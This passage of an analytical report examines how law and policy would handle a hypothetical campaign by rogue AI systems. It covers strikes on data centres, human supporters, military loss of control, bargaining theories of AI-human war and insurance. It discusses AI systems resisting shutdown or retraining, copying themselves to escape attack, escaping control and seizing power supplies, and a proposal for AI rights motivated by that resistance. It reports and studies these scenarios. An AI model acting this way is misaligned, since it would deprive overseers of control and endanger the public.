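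Vincent Boulanin, an expert interviewed by Euronews (2026), thought the infrastructure was very likely purely civilian, which would make the attack unlawful. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) says there would be a serious case for attacking a data centre that materially sustained military intelligence or AI-enabled targeting, but that this doesn't make these strikes lawful. The disagreement is mostly about what was running on the servers, which outsiders can't see.

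Suppose that at Stage 3 a government's air force proposes to bomb a commercial data centre on the edge of a city. AI systems in the building are directing drones against the army. The building also hosts patient records and ambulance dispatch for six hospitals. Analysts believe copies of the AI systems exist elsewhere but don't know where or how many. Additional Protocol I contains the most detailed rules on such an attack, and customary law applies broadly the same rules in civil wars.

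#### Is the building a military objective?

An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or disabling it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. The air force's lawyers would need evidence, such as intercepted traffic, that the drones' instructions were coming from this building. Evidence that the hosting company had once rented space to someone suspicious would not be enough.

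The US Law of War Manual, as revised in July 2023, describes a legal duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. An American commander would therefore have to start by presuming that the data centre was civilian. The Department of Defense's *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual* announced the 2023 revision, and there has apparently been no further revision in 2026.

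On the facts here, the building probably meets the first condition. That would be less clear if it held only dormant copies. An object's intended future use can make it a military objective, but a stored file that nobody plans to run is weak evidence of intended use. Under the second condition, if copies at another site could take over at once, attacking the building might not give a "definite" advantage, in which case it would not be a lawful target even if nobody were inside.

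#### Does the hospital work protect it?

Lawyers call an object with both military and civilian uses "dual-use". Just Security discusses Russian warehouses that Ukraine's president said were supplying drone parts. If he was right, the warehouses were lawful targets, whatever else they stored.

The international lawyer León Castellanos-Jankiewicz told The Intercept (2026) that under "the dominant legal view" the entire building can become a military objective once it contributes effectively to military action. The hospital records would not change that. But separate buildings on one campus are separate objects, so one hall would not justify targeting the whole site.

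Hospitals have special protection, which covers buildings and equipment used exclusively for medical purposes. It would cover a server room in a hospital basement but not a commercial data centre with thousands of customers. If AI systems took over the server room, an army would normally have to give a warning and time to comply before attacking it. The warning would have no effect on the software, but the staff could use the time to disconnect the machines or move their patients. It is also debatable whether a hospital should lose its protection for something its staff did not do and could not prevent.

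#### Could the army stop the systems another way?

An attacker must take every feasible precaution to reduce harm to civilians. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including the military ones. The air force's commander would have to consider whether the hosting company could disconnect the hostile machines, whether engineers could delete the software remotely, and whether soldiers could enter the building and unplug the cables. A government would usually have at least one of these options in its own country. It might also disable the building's power supply and leave the servers intact, though that would still cut off the hospitals.

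If bombing were the only option that would work, the commander would have to consider when and how to do it. Moving ambulance dispatch to another site first might take six hours and save many lives. The army must also give civilians effective advance warning unless circumstances don't permit it. A warning might let the systems copy themselves elsewhere, and the commander could reasonably keep the strike secret for that reason, but would need some basis for thinking that the systems would notice the warning and could move in time.

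Governments and cloud companies could take some precautions long before a war. *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute UNIDIR, asks whether feasible precautions might require them to keep civilian and military data centres physically apart. It deals with armies' use of commercial clouds. Separation would help less against AI systems that break into data centres, because they could break into civilian ones too.

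#### What is the strike worth if there are copies?

A strike on a military objective is still unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Suppose the commander expects the strike to kill four technicians in the building, and ten patients to die because ambulances are delayed and doctors can't see records. Most lawyers would count the patients' deaths if they were foreseeable, though the causal link weakens as the chain of events gets longer.

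The military gain would depend more on where the systems could run than on how many copies existed. A copy on a disk can't direct a drone without processors. If this data centre supplied most of the systems' computing power, destroying it might weaken the attacks for weeks, even if a hundred copies survived. If the systems had spare capacity elsewhere, another copy might take over within minutes, and the strike would have killed 14 people while interrupting the attacks only briefly.

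There is no formula for combining these possibilities. A commander must make a reasonable judgement on the information available, and a 50% chance of a great advantage counts for less than a certain one. If analysts had no idea which case they were facing, the requirement that the advantage be "concrete" would count against the strike, because hoping that the building mattered is not the same as anticipating an advantage.

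The air force might propose to hit all 20 known sites at once, so that no copy could take over. Several states said when they joined the Protocol that they would judge the military advantage from an attack as a whole, not from its isolated parts. That would make it easier to justify hitting each building, but the commander would also have to add up the civilian deaths at all 20 sites.

On these facts, bombing the building on the first night would probably be unlawful, because the hospitals were still connected and nobody had tried to disconnect the machines. The legal case for bombing would be much stronger a day later if the hospitals had moved their services, attempts to disconnect the machines had failed, and the drones were still taking orders from the site. The AI systems' own survival would not count in the legal assessment on either night.

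#### Could the army attack the software alone?

Deleting the hostile software would raise fewer problems, provided that the operation left the hospital files alone. Lawyers disagree about whether data is an "object". Most of the experts behind the *Tallinn Manual* thought it was not, because it is intangible. On that view, the rules on attacking objects would not directly protect the hospitals' records either. The Red Cross disagrees where civilians depend on the data. UNIDIR asks whether data in a shared data centre could itself be a military objective. An army could delete the AI systems whether or not data counts as an object.

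### When supporters become targets

Civilians are protected from attack except while they are taking a direct part in hostilities. Red Cross guidance from 2009 sets three requirements for direct participation. The act must be likely to harm a party's military operations, or to cause death, injury or destruction. It must cause that harm directly, or be an integral part of a coordinated operation that does. It must also be meant to support one party to the conflict against another. The guidance isn't binding, and the United States takes a broader view.

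Applied by analogy to Stage 4, it gives roughly these results:

| What a supporter does | Direct participation? |
|---|---|
| Arms the drones or chooses their targets | Yes |
| Reports a patrol's position for an imminent attack | Yes |
| Fires on soldiers who try to enter a data centre | Yes |
| Repairs a server that is directing an attack | Arguable |
| Rents servers or sends money | Usually not |
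| Publishes the systems' demands | No |

The third requirement causes a problem if AI systems can't be a party to a conflict, because someone who helps only them isn't supporting a party. At Stage 4, lawyers could avoid the problem by treating the supporters' own armed group as the party. A lone supporter at Stage 3 might never meet the requirement, but police could still arrest him, or shoot him if he was about to kill someone.

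A supporter who arms one drone and goes home regains protection from attack but can still be arrested. Under the Red Cross guidance, members of an organised armed group whose continuous job is to fight can be attacked at any time, even while asleep. The army would need to distinguish them from people who only shared their opinions, and an online group might include thousands of such people.

Some supporters might refuse to leave a data centre in the hope of preventing a strike. Under the Red Cross guidance, they would be civilians, because their presence does not physically stop a bomb. The commander would therefore have to include them when weighing the expected deaths. Some military lawyers would give less weight to the deaths of people who chose to stay. If the supporters blocked the doors against soldiers on foot, they could be taking a direct part in hostilities.

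### Why supporters could not claim combatant immunity

In a war between states, a soldier who lawfully kills an enemy soldier can't be prosecuted for it if he is captured. This protection, called combatant immunity, doesn't exist in a non-international armed conflict, because no government has wanted to give its own citizens a licence to rebel. A human supporter of the AI systems who shot a soldier in battle could therefore be tried for murder even if he had followed the laws of war.

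He would still have rights. Common Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions requires humane treatment and a fair trial before a regular court. Additional Protocol II encourages governments to grant "the broadest possible amnesty" when the fighting ends, though not for war crimes. Governments can be more generous than the law requires, as Lincoln's government was to captured Confederates.

The supporters' position might improve if the second country at Stage 4 joined the fighting on their side. The conflict between the two states would then be international, and captured members of a militia belonging to one of them could be prisoners of war. The Third Geneva Convention sets four conditions for such militias, the first being that they are "commanded by a person responsible for his subordinates". A unit that took its orders from an AI system would fail that condition on its plain wording, so its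 members would have to show that a human officer really commanded them. To meet the other three conditions, they would need to wear a distinctive sign, carry their weapons openly and generally obey the laws of war.

Most charges against supporters would come from ordinary criminal law, such as murder, explosives offences, criminal damage and breaking into computers. Prosecutors would find it harder to charge supporters as accomplices when an AI system had committed the violent act, because an accomplice is usually someone who helps another person commit a crime. They might turn to an old rule about innocent agents, under which a man who sends a small child to steal is himself the thief. That rule would work well against a supporter who gave an AI system its targets, but less well against one who only paid for electricity, because he directed nothing.

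Laws against political crimes raise similar problems. In the United States, seditious conspiracy requires an agreement between "two or more persons" to oppose the government by force. A supporter who plotted only with an AI system therefore could not commit it, though two supporters plotting together could. Armed supporters might also be guilty of treason, which the US Constitution defines partly as "levying War" against the United States.

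Attacking a hospital is a war crime, so a supporter who chose one as a target could be charged with that as well as with murder. Taking part in the fighting is not in itself a war crime.

### When an army's own systems turn on it

An armed force could also lose control of its own AI systems. If its drones began attacking their base, this would not be mutiny under the American military's criminal code, though newspapers would probably call it that. The code's mutiny article applies to a "person subject to this chapter" who acts with "intent to usurp or override lawful military authority", and a drone meets neither condition. A soldier who helped the drones escape might be guilty of mutiny, while one who had merely neglected to check them could be charged with dereliction of duty.

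Earlier accidents with automated weapons suggest that armed forces could deal with a harmful AI system without treating it as an enemy. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft in Iraq, killing three airmen. The armed forces investigated these as friendly fire and examined the equipment, the training and the crews' rules. In 2007, an anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers during an exercise, and officials blamed a mechanical failure.

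The category officers chose would determine who investigated. If they recorded a malfunction, safety investigators would examine the hardware and software, perhaps with the manufacturer. If they recorded a cyber compromise, intelligence and cyber units would look for the intruder. American policy also has a broader term, "unintended engagement". The 2012 version, as quoted by FAS, defines it as force that damages people or objects the human operators "did not intend to be the targets" of military operations. It could result from jamming, a compromised supply chain or an unforeseen battlefield situation, so officers could use the term before they knew the cause.

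None of these categories distinguishes a drone that misreads a sensor from many drones that coordinate against their operators. The SI control incident category comes closer, but only once investigators have ruled out an attacker. If officers logged each attack as a separate malfunction, they might take some time to notice that the attacks were part of a campaign.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

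The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It aims partly to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An autonomous weapon must also stay within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing, according to the text in the ICRC's *United States, Use of Autonomous Weapons*. Anyone who authorises or operates it must use appropriate care and follow the law of war.

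These are requirements for design, testing and use. They should make a loss of control less likely, but they don't help much once a system has ignored its limits, because they rely on that same system to stop or ask for instructions. The directive also exempts cyberspace capabilities, so an AI agent that broke into an army's own network could fall outside it, even if the drones it then took over were covered.

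*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes closing part of this gap. It argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should cover any software agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, not only the drone or missile that does the damage. CSIS made this argument in support of fielding such systems faster, but the wider definition would also help with loss of control, since one compromised planning agent could misdirect hundreds of drones that were all working properly. Just Security proposes a more modest revision with tighter definitions.

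On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, but no new version appears to have become public by early December. The memorandum calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command" (AP, *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans*, 2026) and are "steerable, and controllable" (Mondaq, *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI*).

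The memorandum also calls for contracts to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that the military relies on. Mondaq connects this with the administration's dispute with companies that limit how the government uses their products. Such contracts would keep a supplier from shutting down an army's systems during a war, but they would also keep the developer from stopping a system that the army no longer controlled. The developer might be the only other party able to stop it.

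The number of unmanned systems is likely to grow. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon plans to bring its scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters, which should reach an initial capability by 1 October 2027. The mission statement she quotes is about building cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers, and doesn't cover what the command would do if it lost control of them.

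### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to keep working on one under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. They gave a group of government experts two years to draw up an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

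The experts can build on the elements of a possible instrument that they had already agreed on, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). But UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026, and the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity. About 100 countries favoured binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Under the convention's consensus rule, a single country can block a decision.

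A binding instrument on autonomous weapons would matter mainly before a campaign began. The May 2025 draft that the Lieber Institute describes would ban autonomous weapons whose effects their operators can't anticipate or control well enough to obey the law of armed conflict. A state that fielded such a weapon would be in breach even if the weapon never escaped. If it did escape, the ban wouldn't bind anyone new, and an army facing the weapon would have to follow the ordinary rules on attacking objects.

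## What would be gained or lost by calling it a war?

Calling the campaign a war would help a government send soldiers and rally the public, but would also make the response harder to end. The word implies an opponent who wants something and might settle for less. Some scholars find it useful to see AI systems this way, and have used theories about the causes of human wars to ask whether a settlement with them could last.

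### The bargaining model of war

War destroys lives and property, so both sides should nearly always prefer some settlement to fighting. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why they so often fail to reach one. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies Fearon's answer to AI systems that have roughly human abilities and whose goals conflict with people's. He defines "war" as any large-scale, violent and sustained conflict fought for a goal, so Stage 3 would probably qualify whatever its legal status.

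Suppose that AI systems and humans are competing for computing power worth 100 units. If they fight, the AI side has a 0.3 chance of winning all of it, but the AI side loses 10 units by fighting and humans lose 20. On average, the AI side gets 20 from war (30 minus 10) and humans get 50 (70 minus 20), so both do better with any deal that gives the AI side between 20 and 50. The width of that range, 30 units, equals the total that the two sides would lose by fighting.

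Goldstein treats the cost as a share of the prize that war destroys. If the AI side wins with probability p and war destroys a share d, the AI side expects p(1 − d) and humans expect (1 − p)(1 − d). With d at 0.3, the AI side would accept anything above 21 and humans would concede up to 51, which is nearly the same range. (The paper gives the top of the range as (1 − p)(1 − d), but that is what humans would keep. The most they would concede is 1 minus that amount.)

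In Fearon's account, rational opponents still fight if they disagree about who would win or can't trust each other to keep a deal. Goldstein argues that both problems would be unusually bad between humans and AI systems.

### Disagreement about who would win

If the AI side put its chance of winning at 0.7 and humans put it at 0.3, the AI side would demand at least 60 and humans would offer at most 50, so they could not reach a deal. In this example, that happens whenever the AI side's estimate exceeds the humans' by more than 0.3.

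Goldstein gives several reasons why the winner would be hard to predict. Nobody can convert a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of victory. There has been no earlier war of this kind to learn from, and some human weapons, such as biological ones, may be useless against software. Developers have little insight into how their models reach decisions.

Uncertainty would not cause a war if both sides were equally unsure. But Goldstein thinks they may analyse the same evidence differently, and each has a reason to bluff. Humans may also be overconfident because they see AI systems as tools. In the example, a government certain of victory would still concede up to 20 to avoid the losses from fighting, which is exactly the least the AI side would accept. If the AI side were even slightly more confident, the two sides could not reach a deal.

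The incidents of 2026 support Goldstein's argument about poor information. OpenAI took nearly two months to document what its own agent had done to the Medicare portal. Goldstein's claim that the two sides would reason differently is less certain, because current models learn from human writing, including much military history.

### Deals that neither side can trust

Suppose instead that both sides agree that the AI side's chance of winning is 0.3 today but expect it to rise to 0.7. The AI side will then demand at least 60, leaving humans with no more than 40. Humans can expect 50 if they fight now, so they have a reason to attack while they are stronger. The AI side could promise to go on accepting 35, but once it was stronger it would have no reason to keep the promise. It could offer humans a larger share today as compensation, but even everything it has now may not be enough if the new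 balance of power will last for decades. The AI side can also foresee that humans have a reason to attack, so it might strike first.

Goldstein expects such a shift because models improve predictably with more data and computing power, sometimes gain new abilities suddenly, and may increasingly improve one another. Sudden gains would be the most dangerous, because rational opponents may still be able to avoid war if power shifts gradually, as Fearon found. In 2023 a team at Stanford questioned the evidence for sudden gains, arguing that many of them appeared only because tests used all-or-nothing scoring, and that the same abilities grew smoothly on finer measures.

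The terms of some bargains would themselves change the balance of power. An AI system would become weaker as soon as it accepted an off-switch, for example, and stronger if it won the right to improve itself. At Stage 1 the agents demand freedom from human control, so any talks would be about concessions of this kind.

Lack of trust could also make a war more destructive once it had begun. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the fighting and 0.1 if neither does. If only one does, that side gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side will therefore hold back only if it expects the other to. Human enemies have often limited their wars by relying on obvious dividing lines, such as a coastline or the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons. In the Korean War, China and the United States did not attack each other's territory.

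These limits work best when both sides have similar things to lose. AI systems may have no civilians, cities or homeland to protect, and their data centres may be inside human cities. Goldstein fears that such a conflict would move towards total war. That seems too pessimistic about the human side, because an army's duty to spare civilians does not depend on the enemy having any. The argument is more convincing about the AI side, which would have less to lose by attacking hospitals.

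Goldstein suggests better tests of AI capabilities, limits on how fast those capabilities grow, and clear distinctions between civilian and military AI systems. He also has bolder ideas, such as giving AI systems their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica, or matching each human city to a computing cluster that humans would destroy if the city were attacked. Some of his proposals conflict. For example, he suggests building AI systems in very different ways so that they find it hard to act together, but systems that couldn't act together also couldn't keep a peace deal.

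### The case for giving AI systems rights

Goldstein also recommends trade, because trading partners have more to lose from fighting. Salib and Goldstein (2026) develop this into a legal proposal in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. A company owns its AI system and can delete or retrain it at will, with the state's backing, so a capable system with different goals would have a reason to resist. Totschnig (2023) had already argued in *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence* that researchers were neglecting the possibility that an AI would see humans as a threat to its existence and deliberately try to eliminate them.

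Salib and Goldstein model the conflict between humans and an AI system as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither attacks than if both do. Each gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Threatening the AI system with punishment changes little, because it already expects humans to shut it down.

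A contract not to attack would not help, since a successful attack might leave no courts and nobody to sue. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be switched off would be enough. It would benefit AI systems only by making humans worse off, so the systems would expect humans to withdraw it. The result also depends on the payoffs assumed. If a surprise attack yielded 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give up more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile for the AI side. That would give them less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the AI side alone.

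Salib and Goldstein propose instead that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. An AI system could then trade a vaccine design for computing time, in a deal small enough for ordinary courts to enforce. In their model, each trade gives each side a payoff of 3, so after 1,667 trades each has earned more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking. But they think rights to privacy, self-improvement or unsupervised copying would probably make humans less safe.

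Some evidence suggests that trade reduces violence between people. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less conflict between Hindus and Muslims in Indian cities where the two groups had historically traded. In an experiment, giving Israelis the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares made them more likely to vote for peace. However, trade does not guarantee peace. Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914.

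The model also depends heavily on a long future of trade. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting (valuing later gains less than immediate ones) and say that including it would generally just require more trades. More trades wouldn't always be enough, though. If each trade had a one in a thousand chance of being the last, the whole series would be worth only about 3,000, which is less than a surprise attack. The paper's numbers are only illustrative, but an AI system that expected its owner to replace it next year might well reason this way. Salib and Goldstein also accept that, even with these rights, each side would do best to attack if it expected the other to.

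### Is there anyone to make peace with?

A much stronger AI system might have no reason to bargain. Goldstein accepts that his model would not apply to such a system, just as it does not apply to people who step on anthills. If the system was short of computer chips, trade could continue for a while, because it could pay humans to do work that would otherwise require chips. But if it was short of energy, Salib and Goldstein think it would have a strong incentive to take over the power supply and let people starve. For the people affected, that would be more like a natural disaster than a war that could end in a negotiated peace.

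A weaker system might also be too alien to bargain with. *The danger of AI in war* (2024), published in the Australian security publication The Strategist, reports that AI models in wargames were more likely than humans to escalate, and argues that AI weighs risk and reward in an entirely different way. Those games used older models, and a preference for escalation would not by itself make bargaining impossible. A system with no stable goals would be a bigger problem, because there may be nothing an offer could satisfy.

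Even a willing system might be unable to make a lasting deal, because a copy of it in another country might not consider itself bound by it. If hundreds of copies had made separate deals, a single copy that broke its deal could restart the violence for all of them.

Perhaps the most serious objection is that the proposed rights would strengthen the AI systems. In Salib and Goldstein's own example, the system receives computing power to use as it wishes, so it could make itself more capable, which they don't want to give it a right to do. Humans who saw this happening would have a reason to attack early, by the reasoning in Goldstein's paper on war. Salib and Goldstein reply that where the rights would have any effect, the expected effect is beneficial. Their argument is strongest for systems that want something limited and can't easily turn wealth into power.

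The proposal would have to be in place well before a campaign began. If a government offered these rights at Stage 3, it would be rewarding the attacks and might encourage more. It could still discuss a ceasefire without calling the campaign a war, since police regularly negotiate with hostage-takers.

### War, crime or disaster

A government could organise most of its response around any of these three ideas, and it would probably need some elements of each.

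| | War | Crime | Disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fast once leaders agree on an enemy | Inquiries start at once, but trials take years | Fastest, as nobody has to identify a culprit |
| Main powers | Lethal force and detention without charge | Search, seizure and arrest | Evacuation, requisition and closing services |
| International cooperation | Strong among allies, dangerous with rivals | Possible with rivals, but slow | Easiest, as it accuses nobody |
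| Risk of abuse | Highest, especially for suspected supporters | Lowest, if courts remain independent | High, because orders can bind everyone |
| Ease of ending | Hard without an enemy who can surrender | Each case ends with a verdict | Easier once services return |

At Stage 2 a disaster response would save the most time. A health minister could send generators and move patients while investigators were still looking for the cause. Other countries would also find it easier to help, because a country that might refuse to join a war could easily send engineers. Greece and Turkey were hostile neighbours in 1999, but each sent rescuers when the other had an earthquake that summer. Such help is not guaranteed. Myanmar's military government obstructed foreign aid for weeks after a cyclone in 2008.

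The weakness of the disaster approach is that AI systems, unlike a flood, might adapt to the defences officials build, and an agency concentrating on repairs could miss the signs of a second attack. The word "disaster" also makes it easier to forget that a company built the systems. So does "war", because it directs public anger at the machines.

A criminal investigation would keep attention on the people who built, released or helped the systems, but it is the slowest approach when the evidence is abroad. In 2013 a panel advising President Obama found that the United States took about ten months on average to answer foreign requests for evidence. Governments can ask one another much sooner to preserve data, but preserving it doesn't stop an attack.

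Calling it a war would help most at Stage 3, when the police could not deal with the drones alone. But governments can also use soldiers under emergency law, so the main gain would be wider authority to kill and detain people, and there might be no people on the other side by then. If so, the extra powers would add little against the machines but would endanger anyone the government accused of helping them. The recent American strikes on suspected drug boats show how far a government can extend a claim to be at war.

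### The "war on terror"

Nine days after al-Qaeda's attacks of September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush told Congress that the war on terror would not end until "every terrorist group of global reach has been found, stopped and defeated". No treaty or surrender could meet that goal, because new groups could always appear.

The effects are clearest at Guantánamo Bay. The United States has held about 780 men there since January 2002, and 15 were still there in January 2025. Under the usual rule, an army may hold captured fighters until the fighting ends. In 2004 the Supreme Court accepted this rule for the war in Afghanistan, but warned that its understanding might "unravel" if the conflict turned out to be entirely unlike earlier wars.

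The criminal courts moved faster in comparable cases. Ramzi Yousef organised the 1993 World Trade Center bombing and fled abroad. Police caught him in 1995, and an ordinary federal court convicted him of the bombing in 1997. By 2025, more than 20 years after their capture, no court had tried the men accused of planning the 2001 attacks. The cases differ in scale, but a major reason for the delay is that lawyers have spent years arguing about whether torture tainted the evidence.

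The laws of war forbid torture, but the Bush administration made the abuse easier by denying its prisoners both the rights of criminal defendants and the basic protections of Common Article 3. The Supreme Court ruled in 2006 that Common Article 3 did apply. In 2014 a Senate committee reported that the CIA had held at least 119 people, of whom at least 26 did not meet the agency's own standard for detention. The human supporters at Stage 4 could face similar treatment if a government called them enemies but denied that they were in an armed conflict.

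Emergencies can also be hard to end. Presidents have kept renewing the national emergency that Bush declared on 14 September 2001. France's state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015 lasted almost two years, and Parliament wrote several of its powers into ordinary law. So avoiding the word "war" would not be enough to prevent permanent emergency powers. A fixed expiry date and independent courts would be better safeguards.

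A government that promised to defeat every rogue AI would be setting a goal as open-ended as Bush's in the war on terror, since it might never find the last dormant copy. It could instead promise to stop particular systems from attacking hospitals and power supplies, and to give up its extra powers after a fixed period without attacks.

### Who would pay for Stage 2?

Property insurance policies often exclude damage from war or insurrection, because a single war could bankrupt an insurer. Whether those exclusions applied at Stage 2 would depend much more on the wording of each policy than on what the government called the attack.

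The leading American case began in September 1970, when two members of the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine hijacked a Pan Am jumbo jet after it left Amsterdam. The group blew up the plane in Cairo just after the passengers escaped. The plane was worth about $24 million, and several insurers refused to pay, citing exclusions that included war, "warlike operations" and insurrection.

In *Pan Am v. Aetna* (1974), a federal appeals court in New York ruled against the insurers. It held that war meant hostilities between governments, or between groups that acted as governments, and that an insurrection required a violent uprising by people who specifically intended to overthrow a government and take over its powers. The insurers had to prove that an exclusion applied, and the court interpreted unclear wording against them.

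On that approach, the insurers would probably have to pay for otherwise covered losses at Stage 2. The AI systems are not a government, and a demand for freedom does not prove that they want to govern anyone else. If a manifesto later appeared in which the systems said they intended to replace the government, the insurers would have a better argument that the blackout was part of an insurrection. They would still have to show that whoever wrote the manifesto had caused the blackout, and that an insurrection can happen without people.

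*Merck v. Ace* (2023) was about a cyberattack. In June 2017 the malicious program NotPetya spread from Ukrainian accounting software to some 40,000 computers at the drug company Merck, which put its losses at about $1.4 billion. The United States and other governments blamed Russia's military. Merck's insurers denied coverage under an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action" by a government or an authority using military forces.

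A New Jersey appeals court held that the exclusion required military action and did not apply to a cyberattack on a civilian company, even if Russia was responsible. The remaining insurers settled in January 2024, before the state's highest court could hear the case. An insurer relying on the same clause at Stage 2 would have two problems, because no government had acted and the hospitals were civilian. Even if investigators later found that a foreign state had secretly directed the systems, a hospital might still win because it is civilian.

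Insurers have since written clauses for cyberattacks. In August 2022 the London insurance market Lloyd's told its members that, from the end of March 2023, their standalone cyber policies must exclude state-backed attacks that significantly impair a country's ability to function. Model clauses for the market list health care and utilities as essential services, so the damage at Stage 2 is the kind they describe. But the clauses apply only if a state carried out, directed or controlled the operation.

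The new exclusion would not apply if the systems acted on nobody's orders, but a hospital could lose its cover for the same damage if a state was behind them. The insurer would have to prove the state's involvement, which could take months or years. In the meantime, the hospital might not know whether it could afford repairs.

The hospital's claim could also fail for reasons unrelated to war. Many cyber policies exclude failures of outside power suppliers, and property policies often pay for lost business only after physical damage. Insurers could also avoid arguing over whether the event was war by excluding AI. Standard wording for excluding claims about generative AI from general liability policies became available in the United States in January 2026.

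Politicians' statements may have little effect on these contracts. President Bush called the attacks of 11 September 2001 "acts of war" the next day, but insurers generally did not rely on their war exclusions and paid out more than $30 billion. In 2014, however, the court that had decided the Pan Am case held that the same attacks were an "act of war" under a pollution law. That ruling protected the airlines and the owners of the World Trade Center from a claim for dust cleanup costs.

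A formal declaration of war could have a more direct effect. The US government shares insurers' losses from a terrorist attack if the Treasury certifies it, and the law requires that an "individual or individuals" commit the attack. Stage 2 would therefore probably not qualify if only AI systems were responsible, but a bombing by human supporters at Stage 4 might. The Treasury can't certify an act that is part of a war declared by Congress, except for claims for compensation by injured workers. So if Congress declared war on the AI systems and their supporters to show resolve, it might cut off federal help with other insurance claims.
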